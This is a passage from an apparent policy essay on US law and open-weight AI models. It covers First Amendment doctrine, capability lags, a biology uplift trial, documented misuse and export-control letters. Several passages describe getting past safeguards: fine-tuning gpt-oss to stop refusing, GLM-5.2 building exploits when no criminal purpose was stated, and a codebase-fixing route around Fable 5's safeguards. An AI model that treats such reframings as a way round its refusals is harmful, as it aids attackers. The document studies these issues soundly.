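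Nobody can read Kimi K3 as Lamont could read his magazine, but Stanley's films were also no use to him without a projector, and the accountant wants the weights for what they will produce. A stronger objection to the comparison is that the films had fixed contents, which Stanley meant to watch. A model has no particular message until somebody asks it something, and it can also do things unrelated to reading, such as operate other software.

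*Stanley* has important limits, too:

- The Court said that governments could still ban possession of drugs, guns and stolen goods. It also expressly left open laws against keeping documents that could be used to injure the United States, which is close to what officials would say about a dangerous model.
- In 1973 the Court held that Congress could forbid people to import obscene films even for private viewing. A right to keep something at home may therefore not include a right to obtain it from abroad, which matters for a bill like Senator Hawley's.
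- In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) the Court let Ohio punish the possession of child sexual abuse images at home, because the market for them harms children.

None of these quite fits a model. Obscenity has almost no First Amendment protection, so the government has more freedom to keep it out of the country than to keep out *Peking Review*. Keeping a file of weights doesn't injure anybody in the way that keeping child abuse images does. If Congress banned possession of Kimi K3 because of what the model could do, a court that saw any speech in the case would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would find this ban harder to defend than a limit on release, because it would have to justify criminalising so many harmless owners in their own homes.

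Sites that host models could cite Smith v. California (1959), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Eleazer Smith, a Los Angeles bookseller who had an obscene book in his shop. The Court reasoned that if the law held booksellers responsible for books they hadn't examined, they would stock only the few they had examined, and customers would lose access to the rest. A law that punished Hugging Face for every altered copy of a banned model, whether or not it knew about the copy, would have the same drawback. But the argument helps only if a court first agrees that the files, or what people do with them, deserve protection as speech.

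### Running the model

A person who types a question to a model and reads the answer is plainly using language. It is harder to say whether the step in between, when her computer multiplies numbers, counts as speech. According to *Corley*, instructing a computer is "never protected" in itself, even if one calls it communication. On that view, starting llama.cpp is conduct that the First Amendment does not in itself protect.

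Rozenshtein opposes general First Amendment protection for distributing weights, but he says that restricting access to them may violate users' rights if it prevents them from using a model. The object code on a video game disk isn't speech, but the government can't ban the game's sale because that would stop people from playing it. Under this argument, the First Amendment protects what the user does with the file, so a court doesn't have to decide whether the file itself is speech.

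This argument applies only to the extent that the use is expressive. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit considered a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers had advised customers to follow its signals without using their own judgment, and the court decided that signals used this way weren't speech. The accountant reads what Muse Glimmer writes, corrects it and decides whether to send it, so her use looks much more like reading and writing. If she told an AI agent to log into her clients' bank accounts and move money, the model's output would go straight to other machines. That would be closer to *Vartuli*, and a government could regulate it without much concern for the First Amendment.

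Even if the First Amendment fully protects a letter that someone writes with a model's help, it doesn't automatically protect the model, the graphics card and the electricity needed to produce it. A newspaper has to follow the fire code even though its printing press is essential to its speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop because people were using the premises for prostitution, and it did so without applying First Amendment scrutiny.

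Courts review a law more strictly when it singles out the tools of expression. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that large newspapers used, even without evidence that the state meant to punish the press. A limit on graphics cards that draw more than 500 watts would affect gamers and scientists too, so it would probably face only rational-basis review. A law against running language models at home looks more like the tax on ink, because these models are made to produce language.

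Salib and his co-authors accept that models are tools for expression and that such tools get some protection, though less than speech itself. They compare a safety rule to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry summer, which stops protesters from burning effigies but is still constitutional. The comparison is fair for a rule that targets a real hazard, but less fair for one that treats every model above a certain size as hazardous, since most are not.

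Intermediate scrutiny therefore seems the most likely test for a ban on running models locally, and it would give the accountant a real chance. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Court applied this test and struck down a Massachusetts law that kept people 35 feet away from the entrances to abortion clinics. The state had an important interest in keeping the entrances clear, but it hadn't shown that it had seriously tried narrower measures, such as prosecuting people who blocked the doors. A court would similarly ask a government that banned all large local models whether it had seriously tried prosecuting fraud and hacking. A ban on one model would be easier to defend if good tests had repeatedly shown that the model could do exceptional damage.

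The government would also argue that the accountant can use a hosted model instead. Courts consider whether people have other ways to express themselves, and Rozenshtein notes that most AI users already rely on closed models or the cloud. The accountant would reply that she needs to keep her clients' files private. That is mainly a privacy interest, which the First Amendment doesn't protect directly. But someone who knows a company is recording her questions may decide not to ask about her illness or politics, and the Court in *Lamont* was worried about this kind of hesitation.

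### Reading and sharing what the model writes

First Amendment protection is strongest for a model's output, although the one prominent ruling on the question did not grant it. A 14-year-old boy in Florida became attached to a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character, and he killed himself after a last conversation with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She wrote that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and she was not prepared to treat them as speech at that stage.

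The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling. It doesn't bind other judges, and it left the company free to raise the argument again with more evidence. She had also accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, and most defenders of AI output now begin with that right.

In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the technology think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that it doesn't matter whether a person wrote the words, because a reader can weigh an idea and reject it whether it came from a communist magazine or a machine. Volokh, with Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, took a similar position in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They thought a model's developers might have some rights in what it writes, but they put more weight on users' rights to read and to speak with the model's help.

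Judge Conway looked for a human "expressive choice" behind the chatbot's words, an idea she took from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barthold replies that people make many such choices when they select training data and decide what the model should refuse. He also thinks the requirement is unworkable, because Jackson Pollock didn't know where each drop of paint would land, and nobody doubts that his paintings are expression. This is a good answer to a rule that demands control over every word, but Pollock could see each painting and decide when it was finished. Meta never sees the letter Muse Glimmer writes in Ohio, so it is hard to call that letter Meta's expression.

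Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue that model output is generally not human expression. A chatbot may tell a user that Paul was the best Beatle, for example, when neither the user nor anyone at the company thinks so. They think the law should usually give this output weaker protection than human speech, and should do so to protect listeners and people who use models as tools. Yet they agree that a court would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. The two sides therefore differ less over censorship than over safety rules, such as a requirement that models refuse to give instructions for a biological weapon.

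Courts are likely to apply strict scrutiny if the government restricts the answers someone can read from a model at home because it objects to the ideas in them. They might apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule that targets a model's dangerous functions and limits some text only incidentally. The question is simpler when a user shares the output. An accountant who signs a letter the model drafted and sends it to a client adopts the words as her own, and a court is unlikely to care that a machine suggested them.

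She is also responsible for them. If she uses the letter to lie about an investment and get the client's money, that is fraud, and if the letter falsely calls a rival a thief, it may be defamation. Instructions for crimes can also lose protection. In 1993 a hired killer murdered three people in Maryland after studying *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. A federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher, which had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals. Someone who used a model to write a similar manual and sold it with the same intent could expect the same treatment. But the concession was central to the ruling, and few people who share a model's answers or publish its weights intend to help criminals.

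## What private hardware can run, and how much harm that adds

If a court applied intermediate scrutiny to a ban on a local model, the government would need evidence of what the model can do on privately owned hardware and how much harm it adds. Evaluators have measured the abilities of large open models fairly well, but they know much less about small ones and even less about how much harm the models add.

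Two delays separate a closed model's reaching a level of ability from that ability being available on home hardware. The open-weight lag is the time until an open-weight model matches the closed one. The home lag is the further time until an equally able model fits on one gaming card. People often mix up the two when they say that open models are "a few months behind". Kimi K3 doesn't fit on a gaming card, so it is evidence only about the open-weight lag.

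### From closed models to open weights

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, such as attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen of them suit a technical person with little security experience, while eight normally take someone with at least ten years in the field. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models that came out four months earlier.

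AISI also had models attack simulated company networks. One has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to break into completely. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new. Nobody defends these networks, and setting off an alarm doesn't count against a model. A good result shows that a model can attack a poorly guarded system, which is easier than attacking a bank.

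These tests produced the estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The estimate covers only hacking.

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its method favors open models, because it counts one as having caught up once the older closed model's lead is within statistical error. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones.

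The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including two kept out of developers' reach. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit the results, then finds the older American model with the most similar ability. The closest match for DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was about eight months older. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a lag of only two months.

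CAISI scores models on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, then one of the leading closed models, scored 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it level with a closed model from six months earlier overall, and with one from four months earlier on hacking. Its successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models on hacking in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

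| Who measured | Open model | What they tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on whole networks | Almost 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All fields | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
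| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

A short lag can hide a large difference in ability, because closed models sometimes improve in jumps. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a popular index in June 2026, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model already scored 60. The Decoder reports that when AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3 together, it beat GLM-5.2 at hacking but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. People can therefore make open models seem more or less alarming by choosing whether to quote the lag in months or the difference in scores.

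The lag also measures past progress, and AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open models would soon match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Judging by GLM-5.3, open models do not seem to be falling much further behind.

### From open weights to a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the abilities of the best closed models take 6 to 12 months to reach a single gaming graphics card. This estimate includes both the time open-weight models take to catch up and the further time before those abilities can run on home hardware, so adding the open-weight lag to it, as people sometimes do, counts the same months twice.

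Epoch assumed 4-bit weights and allowed up to 28 billion parameters on an RTX 4090 and 40 billion on an RTX 5090. It then compared the best models within those limits with the best closed models. The models within the limits lagged by about six months on one general index, seven on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and twelve on LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

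Epoch thinks the real lag may be somewhat longer, since developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. Its size limits also assume fairly short conversations. A model that reasons at length before answering may produce 20,000 tokens, which Epoch estimates would increase the working memory needed from about 7 GB to 15 GB. On the same assumptions, an RTX 5090 would have room for only about 25 billion parameters. Newer models such as Muse Glimmer partly offset this because they need much less working memory.

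On LM Arena, small models were improving by 125 points a year and the leading models by 80. If both trends continued, models that run on a gaming card would catch up with those that run in data centres in about two years. That seems very unlikely, because whatever makes a small model better usually helps a large one too.

Epoch's May 2026 scores allow a rough check on the home lag alone. OpenAI's closed model o3 came out in April 2025 and scores 147.3 on the Capabilities Index. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B, which is too big for any gaming card, followed in July with 145.8. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has only 35 billion parameters and scores 144.9. The open-weight lag here was about three months, and the home lag was about another seven. This is one example, and the scores differ by less than their margins of error, but the total of ten months fits Epoch's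 earlier range.

Ahmad Osman, who builds local AI systems, is less optimistic. In a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, he predicted that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months, or around the end of 2027 (Osman, 2026). Although this is only a forecast by an enthusiast for local AI, it is a useful reminder that benchmark scores may overstate what small models can do.

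### Which models fit which machines

The memory formula shows what each of these models needs. The last column gives its score on Epoch's index, where GPT-5.5 has 158.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Weights at 4 bits | Machine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 22 | 11 GB | Laptop with 16 GB | None |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 35 | 18 GB | Gaming card with 24 GB, or laptop with 32 GB | 144.9 |
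| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | 59 GB | Workstation, or a very expensive laptop | 140.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 118 GB | Workstation with 192 GB | 145.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 397 | 199 GB | Workstation with 256 GB | 146.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | About 1,000 | 500 GB | Server | 151.6 |

Size is a poor guide to ability. Qwen 3.5 Flash outscores gpt-oss-120b, a model more than three times its size that OpenAI published only six months earlier. Qwen 3.5 Plus is eleven times as large as Flash and scores about one point more. A rule that applied only above 100 billion parameters would have covered the weaker OpenAI model and missed the stronger Alibaba one. (Epoch scored versions of the Qwen 3.5 models that Alibaba hosts, and a compressed copy at home may do slightly worse.)

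The hacking results are harder to apply to home computers, because the tests used the largest open models. CAISI ran both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on data-centre chips. A gaming card would also be slow. AISI allowed each attack on a simulated network up to 100 million tokens, and one card generating 75 tokens a second would need about 15 days to produce that many. The actual time would be shorter, because much of the total is text the model reads, which it processes faster than it generates text.

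Cost is less of an obstacle for someone willing to use another company's servers. AISI puts a full 100-million-token run at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, though each would probably make less progress.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence about biological weapons comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. One group could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

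Supporters of open weights can fairly say the trial found no uplift, but it doesn't prove there was none. So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a large effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about nine percentage points lower with AI to six points higher. A six-point increase would have nearly doubled the success rate.

The other results lean slightly towards an effect. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. Even that difference could have been due to chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

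The participants used the leading closed models of mid-2025, which have since fallen well behind, so the trial is a weak guide to how much the best hosted models or GLM-5.3 could help a novice today. It may be a better guide to the help available on home computers, since a model that fits on a gaming card now has about the same general ability as those older models. However, a small model may be less skilled at biology because it may know fewer of the obscure facts that laboratory work depends on. The trial also tested only novices. A trained biologist might benefit more, by getting help with one difficult step, or might not need the help.

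Results on written tests are more worrying. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models first matched its PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024, and now beat them by up to 60%. If models this knowledgeable made so little measurable difference in the laboratory, novices may struggle mostly with handling cells and equipment, which written tests don't measure. AISI adds that models are getting better at helping people as they work, so this barrier could weaken.

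CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a confident, detailed wrong answer would count as dangerous in that test, even though it would probably ruin the experiment of anyone who followed it.

### Testing a model without its safeguards

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it on malicious tasks to try to make the most dangerous version that a capable attacker could. Its researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests, then rewarded it for solving tasks related to biological threats while it browsed the web. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" exercises, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

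The resulting models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss might have let people do slightly more than they could with other open-weight models.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show why it isn't enough to test whether a published model refuses. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) without stating a criminal purpose.

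OpenAI was judging its own product. It had the expertise to train a dangerous version, but also a reason to hope the attempt would fail. Half a year later, Qwen 3.5 Flash, which fits on one card, scored four points above gpt-oss-120b, so OpenAI's reassurance about gpt-oss doesn't cover everything people can now run at home.

### Crimes and attacks on record

The clearest documented harm from local models involves images. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces child sexual abuse material, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted in one month on a single dark-web forum, and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. It warned that offenders could legally download image-generation software and then work offline, undetected. Image generators are smaller than leading language models and have run on ordinary gaming cards for years, so offenders have not needed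 a hosting company.

Much less harm has been documented from language models. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware that used gpt-oss-20b, running locally, to write its attack scripts as it ran. The ransomware was a prototype built by researchers at New York University. It showed that the technique works, but no criminal had used it.

A month earlier, Ukraine's computer emergency team had reported real malware that got its commands from one of Alibaba's open-weight models. The team linked it to Russian military hackers. The malware sent its requests to a copy of the model on Hugging Face's servers, so the hackers misused an open model but didn't run it on private hardware. The break-ins at South Korean banks may not have involved private hardware either, since it isn't clear where the attacker's DeepSeek model ran.

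The largest known attacks used closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic said that Chinese state hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations, and the models that broke into Hugging Face the following summer belonged to OpenAI. Serious attackers may prefer the best models even if a company is watching. But Anthropic could report the attack only because it keeps records of what its customers do. Nobody has such records for local models, so the small number of known cases involving them is weak evidence that their misuse is rare.

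Attackers could already use AI to turn security fixes into attacks. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the fix appears in the browser's public code before the update reaches users, so anyone who can work out the flaw from the fix can attack people who don't have the update yet. Epoch's researchers reported in October 2026 that, in experiments, GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits that need only one click from the victim. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

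Skilled attackers have studied security fixes in this way for decades, so the harm GLM-5.3 adds depends on how many more people could afford to commit this kind of crime. A fair comparison would include what an expert would charge for the same exploit and how long the work would take.

### Help for defenders

Defenders can use the same abilities. Mozilla, for example, could have a model attack each new fix before publishing it, and release the most dangerous fixes faster. Cisco has released Antares, a set of open-weight models that look for flaws in code.

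The best-documented case is still Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a disagreement over how widely that example applies. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, head of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

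Delangue's argument works well for software that updates itself, such as Firefox, but badly for an old hospital scanner that its manufacturer no longer supports. Attackers can choose their targets, so the scanner may matter more than the browser.

Both lags give defenders time to prepare, though the lag for home hardware gives them none against a gang that rents a server. The time helps only if defenders get access to the best closed models and use them.

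No trial comparable to the one by Hong and colleagues seems to have measured the benefit to defenders. There is one good anecdote from a technology company and plausible arguments on both sides, but that isn't enough to say whether open models help defenders or attackers more.

### Compared with what?

Marginal risk can be put into a formula. If *a* is the number of attempts at some crime, *p* the chance that each succeeds and *d* the average damage when one does, then:

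added harm = (a₁ × p₁ − a₀ × p₀) × d

Here 1 stands for the world with the model and 0 for the world without it. The biology trial measured a change in *p*. For fraud, *a* may matter more. If a model's letters are no more persuasive than a swindler's own but he can send ten times as many, the harm could rise tenfold with no change in *p*. Access to a model might also lead people to try something they would otherwise have thought beyond them. A trial can't detect this effect because the researchers tell everyone to try.

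Most of the disagreement is about what belongs in the world without the model. Suppose a determined novice has a 2% chance of carrying out some attack with the internet alone, 5% with the open models already available and 6% with a new open model. If the new model were available only on a monitored server, and the novice had no other AI, his chance would be 3%. (These numbers are invented.)

| Compared with | Chance without the new weights | What the new weights appear to add |
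|---|---|---|
| The internet alone | 2% | 4 points |
| The new model on a monitored server | 3% | 3 points |
| Open models already available | 5% | 1 point |

People who oppose restrictions on local AI usually compare a new model with the models people have already downloaded. By that comparison, blocking this release would lower the novice's chance by only one point, because he would use an older model instead. People who worry about security prefer to compare the new model with the internet or a monitored server, because they want to know how much danger open weights have created in total. They have good reason to worry about the "moving target" that Özcan and colleagues described.

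The monitored server is the most misleading of the three comparisons when older open models are good enough for the attack. It suggests that keeping the new weights private would cut the novice's chance of success to 3%, when he could still get 5% from a model he has already downloaded. It is the right comparison when no existing open model would help him, as might be the case before the release of the first one that could reliably guide someone through making a pathogen.

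The baseline for measuring marginal risk should be what people would do if the proposed rule took effect, so it depends on the rule. For a rule on publishing, the baseline is the best open model already available, tested without its refusals. If the new model is far more dangerous than that, as the first open model with the hacking skills of Mythos Preview might be, its marginal risk is large. For a ban on possession, the baseline is a world in which law-abiding people delete their copies and some criminals keep theirs. Such a ban could remove much less risk than the model added when it came out.

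A better experiment could settle some of this by comparing three groups of novices. One would use the best current open model with its refusals removed, another would use an open model from a year earlier, and the third would have only the internet. This would compare the current model with two of the baselines at once. The experiment would need many more than 153 people because so few novices succeed, and nobody appears to have run it.

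## What US law already lets the government restrict

Officials need a legal power to restrict a model, even if they have convincing evidence that it is dangerous. Congress has passed no general law on publishing, possessing or running model weights. The federal government has instead used older powers over exports, foreign technology and its own purchases, and it could also try economic sanctions. Nearly all of these powers apply to suppliers. By early December 2026, no federal agency appeared to have used any of them against someone running a model at home.

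| Measure | Status | Publishing weights | Having or running them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export rules | Law | Not covered once the weights are public | Not covered |
| Licence letters to one company | Law, but disputed for AI models | Might delay an American release | Not covered |
| Review of new models | Executive order in force, details known only from the press | Voluntary, and reportedly exempts open weights | Not covered |
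| Emergency economic powers | Law, untested on weights | An exception for information may protect it | Probably not covered |
| Rules on foreign technology | Law, untested on weights | Could stop Chinese developers and American hosts | Possibly covered |
| Procurement bans | Law | Not covered | Covered in government work |
| Senator Hawley's bill | Proposal | Would ban imports from China | Would ban downloading, but not keeping a copy |
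| Disclosure of Chinese models | Press report | Not covered | Companies would have to disclose use |

### Export rules and published work

BIS can require a licence only for items that its export regulations cover. Those regulations exclude unclassified software and technology that has been published, meaning that the public can get it and pass it on without restriction (15 CFR 734.7). Posting a file on a public website counts as publishing it. Because Meta posted Muse Glimmer for anyone to download, the accountant in Ohio can email a copy to a colleague in Toronto without a BIS licence. Nobody has settled whether weights are "software" or "technology", but the exclusion covers both.

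The exclusion requires that people be free to pass the file on, so if a developer let everyone download a model but forbade them to share it, BIS could argue that its controls still covered the weights. Muse Glimmer's licence lets anyone redistribute the model. Mistral Large 4 is a closer case, because anyone who offers it as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral. That requirement limits use of the model more than access to it, so the exclusion probably still applies.

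BIS wrote this exclusion and can narrow it. It has already done so for some encryption software and, since 2020, for files posted online that are ready to use for 3D printing a gun. It could add model weights to these exceptions, though it would have to defend the change against a First Amendment challenge. It might also claim authority over weights trained abroad. The abandoned Diffusion Rule covered closed weights trained anywhere if the developer used American chips, as National Law Review notes.

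Even a narrower exclusion would not affect most home users, because the rules cover exports. An American who runs a model on her own computer exports nothing, and downloading one from China is an import. The rules also treat showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but that matters only if the technology is controlled. A separate provision forbids Americans from supporting certain foreign military intelligence services, even with items that the export rules do not otherwise restrict. An engineer who helped such a service in China set up Muse Glimmer could therefore break the law, even though the model's weights are public.

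### The letter to Anthropic

BIS usually publishes rules that apply to everyone, but it can also send an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the government has regularly sent chip companies such letters about particular Chinese customers and doesn't make them public. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge after a letter in April 2025 restricted sales of its H20 chip to China. According to National Law Review, the company's filing to investors was the only public record of that letter.

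On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two closed models. Fable 5 was open to anyone and had safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 was only for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later, a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. A law firm's article on Mondaq says the department allowed 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

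The letter did not describe the danger in detail. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Someone had asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in minimizing the danger, said this had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Asked about a news report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

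Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post that House members from both parties wrote to the administration on 18 June to ask why it had acted and whether Anthropic's rivals should expect the same.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Its main exception, quoted by Tech Policy Press, let Anthropic give a list of approved organisations access to Mythos 5 without a licence. The exception also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but the letter included no exemption for Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. On 1 July Fable 5 returned to users worldwide with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 returned only for approved institutions.

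### Was the letter lawful?

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the first letter and raises problems with both. One was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The other was a BIS regulation on exports that might end up with foreign military intelligence services.

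Section 4817 permits letters to individual companies about technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes the State, Defense and Energy departments. Kessler testified that no interagency review took place before the letter to Anthropic, and that none was required. He may be right about such letters in general, but if the government relies on section 4817, it seems to need an earlier finding that covers models like Fable. Under the section, officials must also consider whether other countries are developing the same technology, how controls would affect American research, and whether controls would limit the technology's spread abroad. Cremean (2026) applies this test to AI in a law journal article and concludes that export controls would bring marginal benefits at best.

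The regulation on military intelligence poses a different problem because it concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter applied to all foreigners. A rule meant to keep Mythos from Chinese military intelligence doesn't obviously justify denying Fable to a programmer in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that concern about foreign spies had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on this ground.

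Both grounds also depend on treating access to a model as an export. When a customer in Toronto uses Fable, she sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, while the weights stay on the servers. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Tech Policy Press adds that the export laws were built around discrete transfers, which an ongoing online service does not resemble. WilmerHale's objection to the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres also applies here, because Congress has not yet passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access.

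Anthropic could have made these arguments in court but chose to negotiate. That was probably sensible for a company losing customers every day, but it meant no judge had to decide whether the government was right.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June after its programmers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. It asked the judge to set the order aside. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding both the export control act and the emergency powers act. Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, feared a precedent that the government could use against OpenAI or any other AI company, according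 to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

Legion got Fable back eight days after it sued, which made its case harder to win because courts normally dismiss a case once there is nothing left to put right. Legion can argue that the department might do it again, and that such orders end too quickly for courts to review. But the export control act also exempts the department from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies, so Legion would have to show that officials acted entirely outside their powers, which judges rarely find. No ruling in the case was known as of early December 2026.

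### Why such a letter fits published weights badly

The letter to Anthropic worked within hours because one company ran both models. Its servers were a chokepoint, though a crude one, since the company couldn't shut out foreigners without also shutting out Americans. The episode suggests that R Street Institute goes too far in arguing that export controls can function only where there are physical chokepoints, such as a shipment of chips with serial numbers.

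If the department sent Meta a similar letter about Muse Glimmer, Meta could stop distributing the file but couldn't disable the accountant's copy. Meta would also have a strong legal argument against the letter, because the weights are already public and so fall outside the export rules. The department could write to the people who have copies, but it doesn't know who they are, and most of them aren't exporting anything. Moonshot is in China and would probably ignore a letter about Kimi K3.

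A letter could do more before a model is published. If government testers found that Meta's next open model was dangerous, the department could tell Meta that it needed a licence to send the unpublished weights abroad. Meta could reply that posting the weights for everyone would be publication, which generally doesn't require permission under the export rules. But wilful violations of those rules carry up to 20 years in prison, so a cautious company would probably delay the release while its lawyers talked to the government. The department would then have some control over American developers' releases, without the published standards and deadlines that a statute could provide.

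### The voluntary review

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models. Developers can give the government access up to 30 days before release, and the order says it creates no licensing requirement. Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have created one, because it invoked no statute authorizing one.

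In early August a White House official said the framework for these reviews was complete, according to Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Three sources told Axios that the White House then decided to show the details only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September, as did Conner in October.

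Outsiders cannot check the press report that the framework exempts open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people, who said the reviews would focus on the best products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-weight models at all.

This kind of exemption is hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can withdraw published weights that later turn out to be dangerous. Open models generally trail the best closed ones, which may be why officials exempted them, but a capability threshold would exempt the weaker open models and still cover the first one that is as good at hacking as Mythos.

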